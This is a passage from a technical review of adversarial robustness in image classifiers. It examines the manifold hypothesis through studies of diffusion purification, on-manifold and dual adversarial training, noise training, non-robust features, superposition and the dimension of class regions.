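| AutoAttack | Fewer steps, direct | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
| Projected gradient descent, averaged over runs | Fewer steps, direct | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |

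All rows of this table are for the same DiffPure defence. Other purifiers lost even more accuracy when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with direct gradients. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0%.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated exact gradients and also found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than originally claimed. According to *ADBM* (2024), even the newer evaluations of DiffPure were insufficient. In its tests, increasing the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 87.9%.

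By 2026, using full gradients had become common in this field. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and cites evidence that averaged projected gradient descent is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training. This is reasonable, but the robustness figures may still be too high.

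DiffPure's accuracy of more than 40% is still a large improvement, because a normally trained CIFAR-10 network classifies almost no images correctly under attacks of this size. The off-manifold explanation predicts an improvement, but so do other explanations.

### What purifiers do to an image

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that purifying an attacked image with a diffusion model generally leaves it further from the clean original than it was before. The paper attributes the measured robustness partly to compression of the image space, which brings inputs that start close together even closer. If a clean and an attacked image are 1 unit apart before purification and 0.2 afterwards, the perturbation reaching the classifier is only a fifth as long, even if both purified images are 5 units from the clean original. When the random noise was fixed, the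 amount of compression predicted how robust the system was.

The other source of protection is the randomness, which degrades the attacker's gradients without making the classifier more correct. An experiment by Nie and colleagues is consistent with this. When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps but kept the same diffusion model and amount of initial noise, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. If the protection came mainly from returning images to the manifold, deterministic denoising should have worked almost as well.

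The 2025 result rules out that purification restores the original image, but it is weaker evidence against a return to the manifold. A diffusion model can replace the texture of a dog's fur with different but equally realistic fur, which would leave the new image far from the original but still on the manifold. A projection would also produce compression, since it removes all differences in normal directions. But blurring compresses images too, without any model of the manifold, so compression alone does not show that purification is a projection.

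*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation, and more often smooth or redirect it.

Measuring compression separately in tangent and normal directions would help show whether a defence acts as a projection or a blur. A projection should remove normal differences and preserve tangent ones, while a blur would not necessarily treat them differently. FONTS or Squiggles would suit this test because their manifolds are known.

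### Imperfect projection or errors within the range

Kindermans and Staats argue that the idea behind projection defences is sound, and that the defences failed because a good model of the manifold is hard to learn. Their own data support this. When they confined the attack to the manifold, few Squiggles became adversarial examples. *LoRID* (2024) adds theoretical support by proving a lower bound on the reconstruction error of a common type of diffusion purifier, which means some error is unavoidable even without an attacker. It also shows that repeating the early, low-noise steps several times can introduce much less error than a single pass with the same total number of steps.

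But Squiggles may be a favourable case. Lin and colleagues studied photographs, using a dataset built so that every image lies in the generator's range. A normally trained network classified 74.7% of the test images correctly, but only 0.3% after an attack that changed only the latent codes. A perfect projection onto the generator's range would leave the attacked images unchanged, so it could not have helped.

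This is the clearest evidence that errors within the range can defeat a projection defence. It does not settle the question for pixel attacks, because the attack limited changes to the latent code and may have changed the pixels by more than a typical ε. A single generator also covers all ten classes, so the attack could have changed an image's true label. Lin and colleagues did not check for this, so some of the reported errors may be correct predictions.

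Both reasons probably apply to photographs. Improving the generative model can address only the first, because the second requires training a better classifier.

### Training on the manifold

In on-manifold adversarial training, Stutz and colleagues attack the latent code of every training image, rather than its pixels, and train the classifier on the decoded result. If on-manifold vulnerability is a form of generalization error, this training should lower test error, and it did. The gain was large on FONTS, especially with few training images, and a learned generator gave nearly the same benefit as the true one. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were worse.

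Because the gain depends on the generator, the classifier might simply benefit from more varied images. Stutz and colleagues controlled for this by training some networks on the worst-case shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image and others on random transformations. Worst-case training gave lower test error and restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST without a generative model. Choosing hard images therefore matters, and the poor results with learned generators on that dataset were due to the generators rather than the method.

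Regular adversarial training had the opposite effect on FONTS, so it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images. Stutz and colleagues also combined the two methods, which improved accuracy but lost some robustness to pixel attacks.

### Dual manifold training

Lin and colleagues combined both kinds of training on photographs. They started with images from ten broad ImageNet categories, trained a GAN on them, and then replaced every photograph with the closest image that the GAN could produce. This gave 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images that lie exactly on a known manifold. Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, minimizes the sum of two losses:

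$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}L\big(\theta,\,G(w_i)+\delta,\,y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}L\big(\theta,\,G(w_i+\lambda),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

G is the generator and wᵢ is the latent code of the i-th image. The first term is regular adversarial training, with ε = 4/255, and the second is on-manifold adversarial training, with η = 0.02. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the test images. Both attacks used 50 steps.

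| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Regular adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On-manifold, one-step attack | 80.8% | 0.03% | 20.2% |
| On-manifold, five-step attack | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Dual manifold | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

On-manifold training raised accuracy by three to six points, consistent with the results on FONTS. The network also learned to handle latent changes to nearly a quarter of the images, but it remained completely exposed to small pixel changes. This is good evidence that the off-manifold weakness is separate, because it persisted while the classifier improved on the manifold by both measures.

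The other half of the comparison, in which regular adversarial training gave little protection in latent space, is less informative. A pixel attack can also move along the manifold, so regular adversarial training would already have covered the latent-space attack if it had stayed within 4/255 of the original pixels. The on-manifold examples must therefore mostly lie outside that limit, and the low figure of 7.2% reflects the size of the changes at least as much as their direction.

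Dual training kept nearly all of the benefit against pixel attacks and most of the gain in accuracy. It was also more accurate than regular adversarial training under all seven kinds of attack that neither method had used in training. Under simulated fog, dual training reached 31.8% accuracy, compared with 19.8% for regular adversarial training. On the original photographs, which the GAN can't reproduce exactly, dual training was more accurate than regular adversarial training without an attack (74.7% versus 71.1%) but less accurate under the pixel attack (34.6% versus 37.3%).

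Lin and colleagues ran the two attacks separately, but Zhang and colleagues used a construction with narrow dips to show that robustness to each attack alone does not guarantee robustness to a combination of the two.

### Training with noise

Kindermans and Staats tested the off-manifold explanation by expanding the training data to surround the manifold, rather than by moving adversarial examples back to it. They did this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel. Under a pixel attack with an L2 limit of 0.15, accuracy rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on curves close to the true boundary, unlike the original network's errors under this attack, and many of these curves would be hard for a person to classify too.

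Their description of the noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images fall inside it, is slightly misleading, because the network is trained on a thin shell far outside the region where the attack takes place. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 on 3,600 pixels has a length of about 4.8, and this length hardly varies from one noisy image to the next. Practically no training image is therefore within 0.15 of a clean one, and the network has to generalize inwards from the shell.

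A linear model shows why this can still work. If n is the noise, with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w\cdot(x+n))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

Training on noisy images thus has the same effect as a penalty on the weights. It reduces the model's sensitivity in every direction, including those in which clean images leave the weights unconstrained. This argument applies only approximately to a ResNet.

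The experiment is the strongest result for the off-manifold explanation on data with a known manifold, though one detail complicates it. Attacks on the noise-trained network changed the image mainly around meaningful parts of the curve. But when Kindermans and Staats split these perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold part. The remaining errors were therefore in the same places as on-manifold errors but were not on the manifold.

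Noise training also became less effective at higher resolution. With 120 × 120 pixels, accuracy was 96.5% under attacks with a limit of 0.15. Allowing the same change per pixel as at the lower resolution requires a limit of 0.30, and accuracy under that attack was 88.5%. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that the benefit is smaller still on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they suspect that surrounding the manifold takes far more data as the number of dimensions grows.

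### Training on generated images

A generative model can also supply extra training images. Sven Gowal and others did this for adversarial training in 2021 and found that diffusion models worked best. In the early 2022 comparison by Nie and colleagues, on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, the network from Gowal's group had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. The best network of the same architecture trained with additional real images reached 62.7%, and one trained with neither generated nor additional real images reached 59.2%. The strongest CIFAR-10 networks have since passed 70%.

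If the generative model is good, the generated images are more points on the manifold. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, more data barely changed the robustness of normally trained networks. But adversarial training gains robustness off the manifold from the extra points, because it attacks each one and so trains the network on more of the surrounding space. This agrees with the earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks overfit.

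DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean test images, had a robust accuracy of 46.8% under Lee and Kim's strongest attack. Using a diffusion model to generate training images helped a classifier reach 65.2% under AutoAttack. The attacks differ, but each is a strong choice for the defence it was used against. So far, knowledge of the manifold has been more useful for training the classifier than for correcting its inputs.

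### Splitting the risk into parts

Zhang and colleagues turned the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold errors into a formula. Their adversarial risk R(ε) is the probability that an attacker can make the classifier's answer differ from the original label by moving the input less than ε. They bound it by four terms:

$$R(\epsilon)\;\le\;R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{nor}}(\epsilon)+R_{\text{in}}(2\epsilon)+R_{\text{near}}(\epsilon)$$

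The terms correspond to the ways in which an attack on x can succeed. Suppose that the attacker reaches a misclassified point x′.

1. If the classifier already gets x wrong, the error counts towards the standard risk, R_std.
2. If x′ lies in a normal direction from x, it counts towards the normal risk, R_nor.
3. Otherwise, project x′ onto the manifold, which gives a point at most 2ε from x. If the classifier gets this point wrong, x counts towards the in-manifold risk, R_in.
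4. If the classifier gets the projected point right, that point has an adversarial example in its own normal direction, although x may not. This is the nearby normal risk, R_near.

The fourth term can be the largest. In the example with 100 narrow dips, it is 99%, while the normal risk is 1% and the other two terms are zero. The fourth term is zero if the normal risk is zero, but not if the normal risk is merely small. A perfect projection makes the normal risk zero, so its error is at most the on-manifold error at distance 2ε.

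Zhang and colleagues tested the inequality on points from a circle in a plane and a flat sheet in three dimensions, so the codimension was always 1. The inequality held, but these tests provide little evidence about adversarial examples. In the simplest test, the true boundary cuts a circle of radius 1 in half. With ε = 0.2, an attacker can move the 12.8% of points closest to the boundary across it, which changes their true label, so even a perfect classifier would have an adversarial risk of 12.8% by this definition. The measured risk was also 12.8%, while the bound was about 40%.

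Training only against perturbations normal to the manifold is meant to improve robustness without losing accuracy. On the flat sheet, it made no real difference. At ε = 0.8, the adversarial risk was 23.4% with normal-direction training, 23.3% with ordinary training and 16.7% with adversarial training in all directions. The network had almost no normal risk left, so the rest of its risk had to come from movement along the sheet, much of which presumably crossed the true boundary.

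The experiments on images agree with the decomposition in broad terms. On-manifold training lowers the standard risk without reducing the risk from pixel attacks, so the normal terms must account for nearly all of the pixel risk. Noise training on Squiggles removes most of the pixel risk and leaves errors near where on-manifold errors occur. But these results can't be used in the formula, because it measures every perturbation by its length in pixel space, while Lin et al. and Kindermans and Staats limited the on-manifold attacks in latent space.

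The nearby normal risk is the least certain part. The noise-trained Squiggles network may be an example, because its errors cluster near the true boundary but depend on off-manifold changes. An attack that changes the latent code and the pixels together, within a limit on total pixel-space distance, would give a direct estimate of this risk. If it succeeded much more often than the two separate attacks combined, it would be a mistake to treat on-manifold and off-manifold robustness as independent goals.

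## What off-manifold perturbations carry, and how robust networks differ

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify clean images from adversarial perturbations alone. This is the main objection to treating off-manifold errors as unrelated to the data. Purifiers and noise training both treat perturbations as uninformative. That seems reasonable if the perturbations lie almost entirely off the manifold, because they would then be expected to have little to do with what separates the classes in clean images.

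### Training on relabelled images

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a normal network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and find a small perturbation that makes the network choose that class.
3. Change the image's label to the target class, so that a slightly perturbed dog now has the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the perturbed images with their new labels, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

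The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues made one version with random target classes and another in which the original class determines the target, so that, for example, all dogs are labelled as cats. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
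|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible content of an image gives almost no information about its new label, so a network that learned only from visible content would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The other version is a harder test because such a network would fit the training labels perfectly, then label every clean dog image a cat and score 0%. The network trained on that version scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations even though the labels were easier to predict from the visible content.

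Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label y (+1 or −1), and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose each input has two independent, normally distributed coordinates. The first has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.1. Either coordinate alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the two together do so 92% of the time. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.2 can make the second coordinate point to the wrong class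 while barely affecting the first.

The most accurate classifier for this data gives the second coordinate ten times the weight of the first. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, its boundary deviates by 79°, and it passes within 0.2 of the class averages. This tilt is necessary for the best accuracy and does not result from overfitting.

### What this implies about off-manifold perturbations

If the perturbations ran entirely along directions in which clean images do not vary, a linear classifier could still use those directions to fit the new labels, but they would not help it classify clean test images. The perturbations must therefore have some component along directions in which clean images do vary. This argument is exact only for linear classifiers, but it makes it unlikely that ordinary perturbations are purely normal to the manifold.

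But the useful part can be small. Shamir and colleagues measured the tangent part at about 18% of the perturbation's length on CIFAR-10. If that part pointed consistently towards the target class, a new network could learn from it without using the rest. The relabelling result is therefore compatible with perturbations that lie mostly off the manifold.

This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that leftover starting weights are the only cause of adversarial examples. Those weights are random and differ between networks, so training one network on patterns that exploit another's leftover weights should not help it classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, which suggests that different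 networks learn the same fragile features.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad to separate the two explanations. In the example with two circles, the score (2 − r) + c(z₁ + … + zₘ) correlates with the label, and a small change to the extra coordinates can flip the score's sign. The score therefore meets the definition, although the extra coordinates contain no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues concede this problem, which they credit Gabriel Goh with raising, and reply that a network trained on perturbations of this kind would not generalize. So the evidence for their account comes from the experiment, not the definition.

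They also ran the experiment in reverse. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those of the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier with good accuracy and some robustness. When they used a normal network's features instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The robustness of an ordinarily trained classifier therefore depends partly on its training images.

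### Replies to the experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects several replies, three of which are relevant to what perturbations contain.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and training on them does not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed non-robust features are the only cause. Adversarial examples can therefore arise whether or not they exploit useful features. The relabelling experiment can't measure how much of an ordinary perturbation consists of useful features, because a new network can reach high accuracy even if only a small part of the perturbation is useful.

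Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. If a perturbation towards "cat" adds a very weak cat-like shape, the new network could learn from that shape without using any fragile features. He found that robust features can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the other version, in which every image labelled "cat" clearly shows a dog and any cat shape would be faint by comparison.

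*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* argues that the result is a special case of learning from another network's errors, for which perturbations are unnecessary. A network's mistakes are not random. If it labels a photograph of a dog "cat", the photograph probably has something in common with cats, and a second network can learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues answer that their experiments work across different architectures, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights. It must be recovering the old network's features, which would help on clean images only if they were real features of the data. I think this answer is right, but the paper still weakens the idea that adversarial perturbations are special.

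### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer with n neurons represents more than n features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A layer can do this if few features are active at once. Activating one feature makes others appear slightly active, and the network learns negative biases that suppress these small errors.

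An attacker can make the errors add up. Suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 25 others. Activating one by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the feature's apparent activation, which a bias can cancel. Activating all 25 by 0.1 adds 0.5. In clean images, these 25 features would rarely be active together.

On this account, the relabelling experiment works because a perturbation activates features that are useful on clean images, but in a combination that never occurs in the data. This would also explain how a perturbation can lie off the manifold and still carry information about the class. The account requires different networks to arrange their features in similar ways, because otherwise a network could not learn from perturbations made for another. Gorton and Lewis propose this interpretation but did not test it.

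Superposition and robustness affect each other, at least in small models that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the models became easier to attack, apart from a temporary dip in vulnerability when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average overlap between features.

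The evidence from realistic networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time, on versions of ResNet-18 that differed in robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. In the last layer they examined, adversarial images made with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while those from a one-step attack activated only 2% more.

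Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason for the better reconstruction, but adversarial training may also make a network drop its non-robust features. The autoencoder would then have fewer features to describe, even if the remaining ones overlap as much as before, and the result would support Ilyas and colleagues equally well. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet change superposition directly in a realistic network, so its contribution there is unknown.

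### Robust networks and readable gradients

The gradient of a normal network's loss looks like noise to a person, while the gradient of an adversarially trained network's loss often outlines the object in the image. Kim and colleagues explained this difference by how close each network's adversarial examples are to the data manifold. They approximated the manifold by training a VAE-GAN on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then estimated each adversarial example's distance from it by passing the example through the encoder and decoder and measuring how far the output was from the input. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks were closer to the approximate manifold than those for normal networks, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still.

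The measured distance includes the VAE-GAN's reconstruction error, so only the differences between networks are informative. These differences fit Kim and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial training removes boundary tilt. The shortest path across an untilted boundary leads towards real images of another class. In their two-dimensional example, training against a stronger attack removed more of the tilt, but they left a test on realistic networks to future work.

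They also checked that the gradients are informative as well as attractive, by removing the pixels the gradient marks as most important and training a new network on what is left. In general, the stronger the attack used in adversarial training, the better the gradient identified the pixels that mattered. But networks with more informative gradients tended to be less accurate.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect readable gradients to robustness off the manifold. They compare a network's response to the off-manifold part of random noise with its response to all of the noise. For very small noise u with the same variance σ² in every pixel, the output changes by about ∇f·u, and the average square of this is σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part of the noise contributes only through the off-manifold part of the gradient, so

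$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\to\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

A network is therefore relatively robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. These are two descriptions of the same property, so the theorem does not explain why robust networks have it.

An explanation is needed because the usual robust training methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues use a penalty on the gradient as their example:

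$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2$$

The network needs some on-manifold gradient because the correct label changes along the manifold, so reducing that gradient eventually conflicts with the first term. Training can shrink the off-manifold gradient without reducing accuracy on the data. This explanation is plausible, but Srinivas and colleagues concede that they have not made it rigorous.

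Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several robust training methods at many strengths, approximated the tangent space with an autoencoder, and compared random perturbations of the same size on and off the manifold. This avoids the problem that there are far more off-manifold directions. As the strength increased, the networks went through three stages:

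- With little or no robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than on it. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network showed the same preference.
- With moderate training, sensitivity off the manifold fell below sensitivity on it, which had hardly changed. The networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most readable.
- With very strong training, sensitivity on the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

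To measure readability, Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the score from a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images. They acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier. Their autoencoder, like the one Shamir and colleagues used, also approximates the manifold only crudely.

They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient follows only the part of the image that determines the label, such as the dog but not the lawn behind it. To test this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction and put noise on either the letter or the digit. A normal network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to it.

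Ilyas and colleagues explain readable gradients without a manifold. For normally distributed classes, they show that robust training acts as if the data varied more than they do. If the true variance in a direction is σ², the robust classifier uses

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where λ is smaller for stronger attacks. In the earlier example with two coordinates, λ = 4 raises the first variance from 1 to 1.46 and the second from 0.01 to 0.31. The weight of the second coordinate falls from ten times that of the first to about half. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages shrinks from 79° to 20°, and the distance from the averages to the boundary grows from 0.20 to 0.95. But accuracy on clean data falls from 92% to 85%.

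The two accounts therefore disagree about what robust training removes. According to Srinivas and colleagues, it first removes sensitivity that contributes nothing to accuracy, whereas in the example it removes sensitivity to a useful feature. The CIFAR-10 curves favour the first view, since accuracy fell steeply only once sensitivity on the manifold fell. However, features can be useful on their own, as the relabelling experiment shows, and still be mostly redundant. A network that can recognize a dog by its shape may lose little accuracy if it stops using a fragile texture that also indicates a dog.

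### The inputs a network assigns to a class

All of this concerns how networks behave near real images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead consider every image that a network would confidently put in a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that increases the log-probability of the class. After each step, they bring pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1, and they stop when the probability exceeds 0.9. With up to a million samples, they then calculate the participation ratio from the eigenvalues λⱼ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components:

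$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It is 8.3 when one direction has a variance of 100 and 50 others have a variance of 4 each. The table compares the participation ratio with TwoNN estimates, which are lower bounds where marked.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
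|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy 0% | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, prompt for a cat, 32 × 32 pixels | 2,650 of 3,072 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | about 20 | – |
| Standard ImageNet network, robust accuracy 0% | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

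For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the set contains all images that closely match a prompt. At full resolution, the set for a prompt of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for a real description, and samples from both looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the input space and is therefore close to every image. If so, networks with lower-dimensional class regions should be more robust. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although they show this in plots and give no correlation coefficient. The distance from random noise to the class region also increased with robust accuracy. They found the same trends on ImageNet.

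The class regions of the most robust networks still differed greatly from the photographs, but some samples from them looked like real objects. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, recognizable horses, dogs and deer came from class regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even so, the samples' main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict.

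The relationship between robustness and dimension is far from proportional. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as in a network with no robustness, and 1,397 for dogs. A network can evidently gain much of its robustness before the dimension falls very far. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension, so the comparison can't show whether reducing it would make a network more robust.

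### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues support the argument with a model in which the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a random position. If a random image and the ellipsoid's centre are both uniform in the cube of possible images, they differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid does nothing to reduce this difference in the D − d directions perpendicular to it. Within its own d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance R of this, where R is the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance is therefore about

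$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big)^2$$

For CIFAR-10, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, with radii between 6 and 30. They chose these radii to match the estimated volume of a non-robust network's class region.

Much of this effect comes from the radii. A ball of radius 1 also has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the same formula its squared distance from a random image is about 470, nearly as far as a single point would be. A region has to be both large and high-dimensional to be close to everything. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations had a length of about 0.3. The model shows how high dimension can bring a class region closer, but it falls far short of explaining how close adversarial examples are.

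### What the dimension measures

Every class region has the same topological dimension. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the image, so if p(c | x) is above 0.9 at one image, it stays above 0.9 throughout a small ball around that image. The ball has D dimensions, so the region does too, however robust the network is. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions. TwoNN estimates should approach 3,072 for every network given enough samples, and for the CIFAR-10 networks they were still rising at a million samples.

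Someone who recognizes a dog in a photograph will still recognize it after a tiny change to any pixel, so the set of images that people would call dogs also has D dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a network accepts with a collection of photographs, which contains only some of the images a person would accept.

The sampling method is a more serious concern. Every search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. For a non-robust network this takes only a small change, so the samples are still almost entirely noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N) = 3,063, where N is the number of images, which is almost the same as the standard network's. The result shows that the class region comes close to nearly every noise image, but not that a typical member of the region looks like noise, because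 each search stops as soon as it enters the region.

For robust networks, the search must go much further, and their readable gradients produce similar shapes each time. The samples then vary in fewer directions, so the lower participation ratio may partly reflect the gradients the search follows. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs and found slightly shorter distances than from noise, but they used these runs only to check the distances. Calculating the participation ratio from those samples would show how much it depends on the starting point.

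The 0.9 threshold may also matter, because it is stricter for robust networks. They typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, while normal networks often give 95% or more, so the threshold includes most photographs for a normal network but excludes many for a robust one.

A classifier can be robust even if its class regions have many dimensions. When c = 0 in the two-circle example, the class regions extend along all the extra coordinates, of which there can be hundreds, yet no perturbation shorter than 1 can fool the classifier. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness requires class regions with as few dimensions as human concepts is therefore too strong in general, though it may still hold for image classifiers trained in practice.

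## Disagreements over what counts as the manifold

Researchers who agree that adversarial examples leave the data manifold can still mean different things by "manifold". Stutz and colleagues use three definitions in a single paper: the output of a known program for FONTS, the span of 50 neighbouring images when they measure distances on EMNIST, and the output of learned generators when they attack. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that people in machine learning often abuse the word, since nothing guarantees that a dataset has the properties mathematicians require of a manifold. The choice matters most for small perturbations, because whether they leave the manifold at all depends on the definition.

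### One photograph and two perturbations

Let x be a colour photograph of CIFAR-10 size, with D = 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and, unrealistically, no noise. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise n to every value, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.0054, or about 1.4 of the 255 brightness levels. The length of n is almost always close to σ√D, which is 0.3. Shamir and colleagues needed perturbations of about this length to fool a CIFAR-10 network, so let δ be an adversarial perturbation of length 0.3. Nobody would notice either change, but the classifier labels x + n correctly and x + δ incorrectly.

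| What counts as the manifold | x + n (sensor noise) | x + δ (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| Support of noise-free images | Off | Off |
| Support of images as cameras record them | On | On |
| Region above a density cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | Same as for noise |
| Range of a trained generator | Off | Off |
| Span of the 50 nearest neighbours | Almost entirely off | Almost entirely off |
| High-variance directions | Mostly off | Mostly off |
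| Images that people recognize | On | On |

None of these definitions distinguishes between the two images. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) describes the support of a distribution as the smallest closed set with probability 1. The support of noise-free photographs could be thin, in which case both perturbations would leave it. If every photograph contains Gaussian noise, the support is the whole space, so no perturbation can leave it.

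A density cut-off does no better. *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (2025) models data as points on a manifold plus Gaussian noise ξ, whose density is

$$\phi_\sigma(\xi)=\Big(\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\Big)^{D/2}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|\xi\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The likelihood of noise ξ around x depends only on its length, so n and δ are equally likely. Kindermans and Staats observed the same thing on Squiggles with Gaussian noise. Gradient attacks did far more damage than random noise of the same length, even though the perturbed images were equally likely.

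Two perturbations with the same probability density can differ this much because the chance of an outcome depends on the density over a whole region rather than at a single point. Along the direction of δ, the noise n typically moves the image by 0.0054, while δ moves it by 0.3, or 55 standard deviations. The noise would move the image that far in that direction about once in 10⁶⁶⁹ photographs. Leaving the manifold therefore can't by itself explain why δ fools the classifier, since n leaves it just as much under every definition.

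### Why density and generators mislead

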